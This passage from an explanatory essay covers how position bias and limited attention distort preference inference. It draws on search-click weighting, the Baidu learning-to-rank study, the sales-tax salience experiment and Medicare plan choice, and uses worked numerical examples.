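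Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel correct for position with inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity is the chance $p$ that the user saw the result, and each click counts as $1/p$ clicks. In the example, a click on the first result counts as $1/0.9\approx 1.11$ and a click on the fifth as $1/0.3\approx 3.33$. The totals are then 200 and 300, the numbers of clicks the two results would have received if the user had seen them in all 1,000 searches.

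To see why this works, let $r$ be 1 if a result suits the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let $o$ be 1 if the user sees it and 0 otherwise. If users click on exactly those results that they see and that suit them, the average weighted click is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{o\,r}{p}\right]=\frac{p\,r}{p}=r$$

The program doesn't need to infer whether a user saw a result and rejected it, because only clicks enter the sum. The method also works with some mistaken clicks, as long as people are more likely to click on a suitable result than on an unsuitable one. But $p$ must be above zero for every suitable result, because a result that nobody reaches gets no clicks to weight. Similarly, an observer learns nothing about object B while the screen stays in place.

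To estimate visibility, the researchers move the top result to a lower position in a random selection of searches. If the first result in the example moves to fifth place, 300 users see it and 60 click on it, compared with 180 clicks at the top. The result hasn't changed, so the fifth position must be a third as visible as the first. The program needs only this ratio to rank the results.

In simulations, a program trained on raw clicks hardly improved as the data grew, while one trained on weighted clicks came close to what it could have learned from a complete set of relevance ratings. This is evidence that having plenty of data does not remove the need for a model of perception, at least when all the data come from the same ranking. With little data, however, raw clicks worked better, because weighting can give a few chance clicks in rarely seen positions a lot of influence. Capping the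 weights reduced this problem. Overestimating the visibility of low positions was also safer than underestimating it.

The team then tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They trained one program on weighted clicks and another on raw clicks from the same 21 days, mixed the two programs' results into a single list, and counted users' clicks on each program's results. The weighted program won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is a gain with real users, though the test was small and again measured success by clicks.

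### Clicks against expert ratings

A much larger dataset, from the Chinese search engine Baidu, covers 1.2 billion search sessions and includes expert ratings, from 0 to 4, of the results for about 7,000 queries. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained programs on the clicks from about 1.8 million of these sessions and compared the programs' rankings with the experts' ratings. Position bias was strong by all four methods used to estimate it.

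The table shows some of the results. The ranking score is higher when results that the experts rated highly come near the top.

| How the program ranks | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Ranking score by expert ratings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from raw clicks | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Learns visibility and relevance together | 0.213 | 7.64 |
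| Matches words, without using clicks | Not applicable | 9.54 |
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |

Both corrections improved the predictions of clicks, but neither clearly improved the ranking, and weighting made it slightly worse. Other corrections brought small gains at best. How the program learned from the clicks mattered more. A program that learned by comparing pairs of results, with no correction for position, scored 8.23. The word-matching formula, BM25, beat every program trained on clicks, even those that used its score as an input.

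The results were just as mixed when Hager and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with the corrections built in. One correction raised the ranking score from 7.25 to 7.46, but weighting lowered it to 6.30. The best of these models scored 8.48 and used no correction.

Hager and colleagues suggest several reasons. The programs learned from results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, while the experts also rated results from much further down. Only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Users may also respond to things other than position, such as the height of a result on the page. The experts may also disagree with the users, because someone who types a query may be halfway through a series of searches and want something an expert couldn't guess from the query alone.

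That last possibility makes the Baidu result hard to interpret as a test of preference inference. The result weakens the case that correcting for visibility improves rankings in practice, but it can't show which ranking Baidu's users would have preferred. To find that out, researchers would need users to judge the results themselves, including those they had overlooked. The scientific search engine and the Baidu study also measured success differently, so their results don't contradict each other. The Baidu study does show that a program can get better at predicting behaviour without getting better at finding what people value, at least as experts judge it. Steinhardt and Evans drew this distinction between predicting behaviour and inferring values.

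### A tax that shoppers knew about

A buyer can also notice a product but overlook part of what it costs. In most American shops, the price on the shelf leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the register. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take this tax into account. For three weeks in a Californian supermarket, they added tags to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants, showing the price with the 7.375% sales tax included.

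Average weekly sales per category fell by 1.30 units for tagged products and rose by 0.84 for other toiletries in the same shop. In two similar shops without the new tags, the gap between the same two groups of products barely changed. From these figures, Chetty and colleagues estimate that the tags reduced sales by 2.2 units from a base of 29, or 7.6%.

They compared this drop with the effect of an ordinary price rise. For these products, a 1% rise in the shelf price reduced sales by about 1.59%, so a rise of 7.375% should reduce them by about 11.7%. The tags should have reduced sales by that much if shoppers had previously ignored the tax completely, and not at all if they had already taken it fully into account. The actual drop was 65% of the predicted 11.7%, so on average shoppers had given the tax about 35% of the weight they gave the shelf price.

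The shoppers knew about the tax but left it out when deciding what to buy. In a survey of 91 customers, three quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer knew whether seven out of eight products were taxable. Similarly, some vision-language models could report what a director saw but still chose the block hidden from the director.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect came from inattention. *Salience and taxation: salience effect versus information effect* (2012) argues that corrected beliefs explain 31% of the drop, based on the same survey, in which 20% of shoppers wrongly thought that toothpaste was tax-free. Chetty and colleagues point out that sales of neighbouring toiletries didn't fall and that sales of the tagged products recovered once the tags came down. They would expect neither if shoppers had learned something new. The strangeness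 of 750 new tags could also explain part of the drop.

Data on beer avoid the problem of the tags. Chetty and colleagues compared how beer consumption responded to changes in two kinds of state tax between 1970 and 2003. On average, a tax that added 1% to the price reduced consumption by 0.84% if the posted price included it, and by only 0.03% if the seller added it at the register. The difference persisted over three years, so people didn't just need time to notice. The sales tax also applies to many other goods, but allowing for this hardly narrows the gap.

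An observer who assumes that shoppers consider the full price will overestimate how much they want what they buy. A deodorant with a shelf price of \$10 costs \$10.74 with tax. If a shopper considers the whole tax, buying the deodorant shows that it is worth at least \$10.74 to her. If she counts only 35% of the tax, buying it shows only that it is worth at least about \$10.26 to her.

Chetty and colleagues infer what shoppers really want from the choices they make when the tax is clearly displayed. This is like limiting the observer's evidence to trials without the screen. The method assumes that shoppers choose well once they see the full price, which purchases alone can't confirm. A shopper who reads the new tag correctly may still be wrong about whether the deodorant works.

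### Estimating which options buyers considered

An observer can't always put up new tags. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) estimates how many options people consider from how their choices respond to prices. If people with an insurance plan compare it with a rival plan, only the difference in price matters, so raising the price of their own plan by \$10 has the same effect on their choice as cutting the rival's by \$10. People who aren't comparing plans won't notice a cheaper rival, but a higher bill may prompt them to look around.

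The table shows how this works with invented numbers. The observer sees only the last column.

| | People who compare plans | Share of those who choose the rival | People who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices as they are | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Rival \$10 cheaper | 20% | 55% | 11% |
| Own plan \$10 dearer | 24% | 55% | 13.2% |

The price difference is the same in the last two rows, so people who compare the plans should choose the rival equally often in both. More people must therefore be comparing them in the last row. Dividing 13.2 by 11 gives 1.2, so the higher bill made 20% more people compare plans. But we can't tell from this ratio what share compared them to begin with, because a rise from 50% to 60% would give the same ratio. To find the starting share, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl need a further assumption, such as that everyone would compare plans if their own became expensive enough.

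They checked a version of the method in a laboratory, where they controlled what people saw. Each of 149 students made 50 choices from random subsets of ten goods from a university bookshop. More expensive goods were more likely to appear on the screen. A standard model, which assumed that the students always saw all ten goods, estimated the effect of each extra dollar on a good's appeal as −0.054. The estimate was −0.173 when the same kind of model included what each student had seen. The standard model underestimated how much high prices put students off because expensive goods were shown more often, an error similar to that of the robot that inferred a taste for flashy packets of peanuts.

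The new method, which used only the choices and prices, gave −0.157 or −0.196, depending on how the researchers fitted it. The standard model was also wrong about goods that students rarely saw. It estimated that one of these was much less attractive than the comparison good, although students who saw both slightly preferred the rarely seen one. The new method got the direction of this preference right, but its estimates for rarely seen goods were imprecise.

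Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied 79,286 older Americans with prescription drug insurance under Medicare Part D. About 94% kept their plan from the year before. If they had all considered every plan, this would imply that they disliked switching as much as losing \$1,224. When the model allows for inattention, the figure falls to \$287, and only 15% of people consider any plan other than their own. People also dislike uncertain medical costs in this model, whereas they seem to like them in the standard model, which assumes they consider every plan.

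These figures matter for policy. Automatically moving people to a cheaper plan could help them if they stay in their current plan because they aren't looking, but it would do them little good if they stay because they hate changing plans, and most would then switch back. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least \$300 would bring large benefits.

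Nobody can check the Medicare estimates against what people noticed or wanted. The estimates depend on the assumptions that the hidden causes of attention are unrelated to people's tastes and that one plan's features can affect attention to another only in limited ways. Without any such limits, different combinations of attention and preference would fit the same choices, which is a version of the trade-off between beliefs and utilities. The method also assumes that people who consider an option know everything relevant about it, which was not true of the shoppers who overlooked the tax. Even the laboratory test doesn't measure preference directly, because its benchmark comes from the students' choices among the goods they saw.

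### A population's tastes and one person's

The estimate that shoppers give the tax 35% of its proper weight may not describe any individual shopper. It would be the same if 35% of them counted the whole tax and the rest ignored it. Similarly, if the fifth result is seen in 30% of searches, each user may look that far down in 30% of their searches, or 30% of users may always look that far and the rest never.

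For a ranking that everyone shares, the difference often doesn't matter. Suppose a news site always puts a gardening article in fifth place. Half its readers like gardening and click on the article 30% of the time when they see it, while the others click 3% of the time. If 30% of each group see the article, dividing the overall click rate by 0.3 gives the correct average appeal of 16.5%, whether or not the same people see it each time.

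The correction fails if attention depends on taste. Suppose 45% of the readers who like gardening scroll far enough to see the article, perhaps because they are looking for it, but only 15% of the others do. Average visibility is still 30%, but the corrected figure is now 23% instead of the true 16.5%. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel rule this out by assuming that visibility depends only on position.

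An average that is right for the population can still lead the site to misjudge one reader. Suppose the site starts with even odds that a reader likes gardening, and the reader then visits 20 times without ever clicking on the gardening article.

| What the site assumes | Chance of no clicks if the reader likes gardening | Chance of no clicks if not | Probability that the reader likes gardening |
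|---|---|---|---|
| Every reader sees the article on 30% of visits | 15% | 83% | 15% |
| 30% of readers always see it and 70% never do | 70% | 86% | 45% |

Both assumptions give the same average visibility and the same total number of clicks. But if the second is true, a site that relies on the first will be fairly confident that this reader dislikes gardening, when it has learned almost nothing. If it then stops showing the reader gardening articles, it will never get the evidence to correct its mistake.

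The site could interpret clicks better if it had records of what was on each reader's screen. Baidu's data include whether a result scrolled out of view, though Hager and colleagues did not use this information. If the article never appeared on the reader's screen, the site should draw no conclusion from the lack of clicks. Even if it did appear, the reader may not have noticed it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating even eye-tracking data as a clue to what people considered, not a direct measure of it.

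For one visit, the site could also put the gardening article at the top of the page, where 90% of readers would see it. If the second assumption is true and the reader clicks, the probability that this reader likes gardening rises from 45% to 89%.
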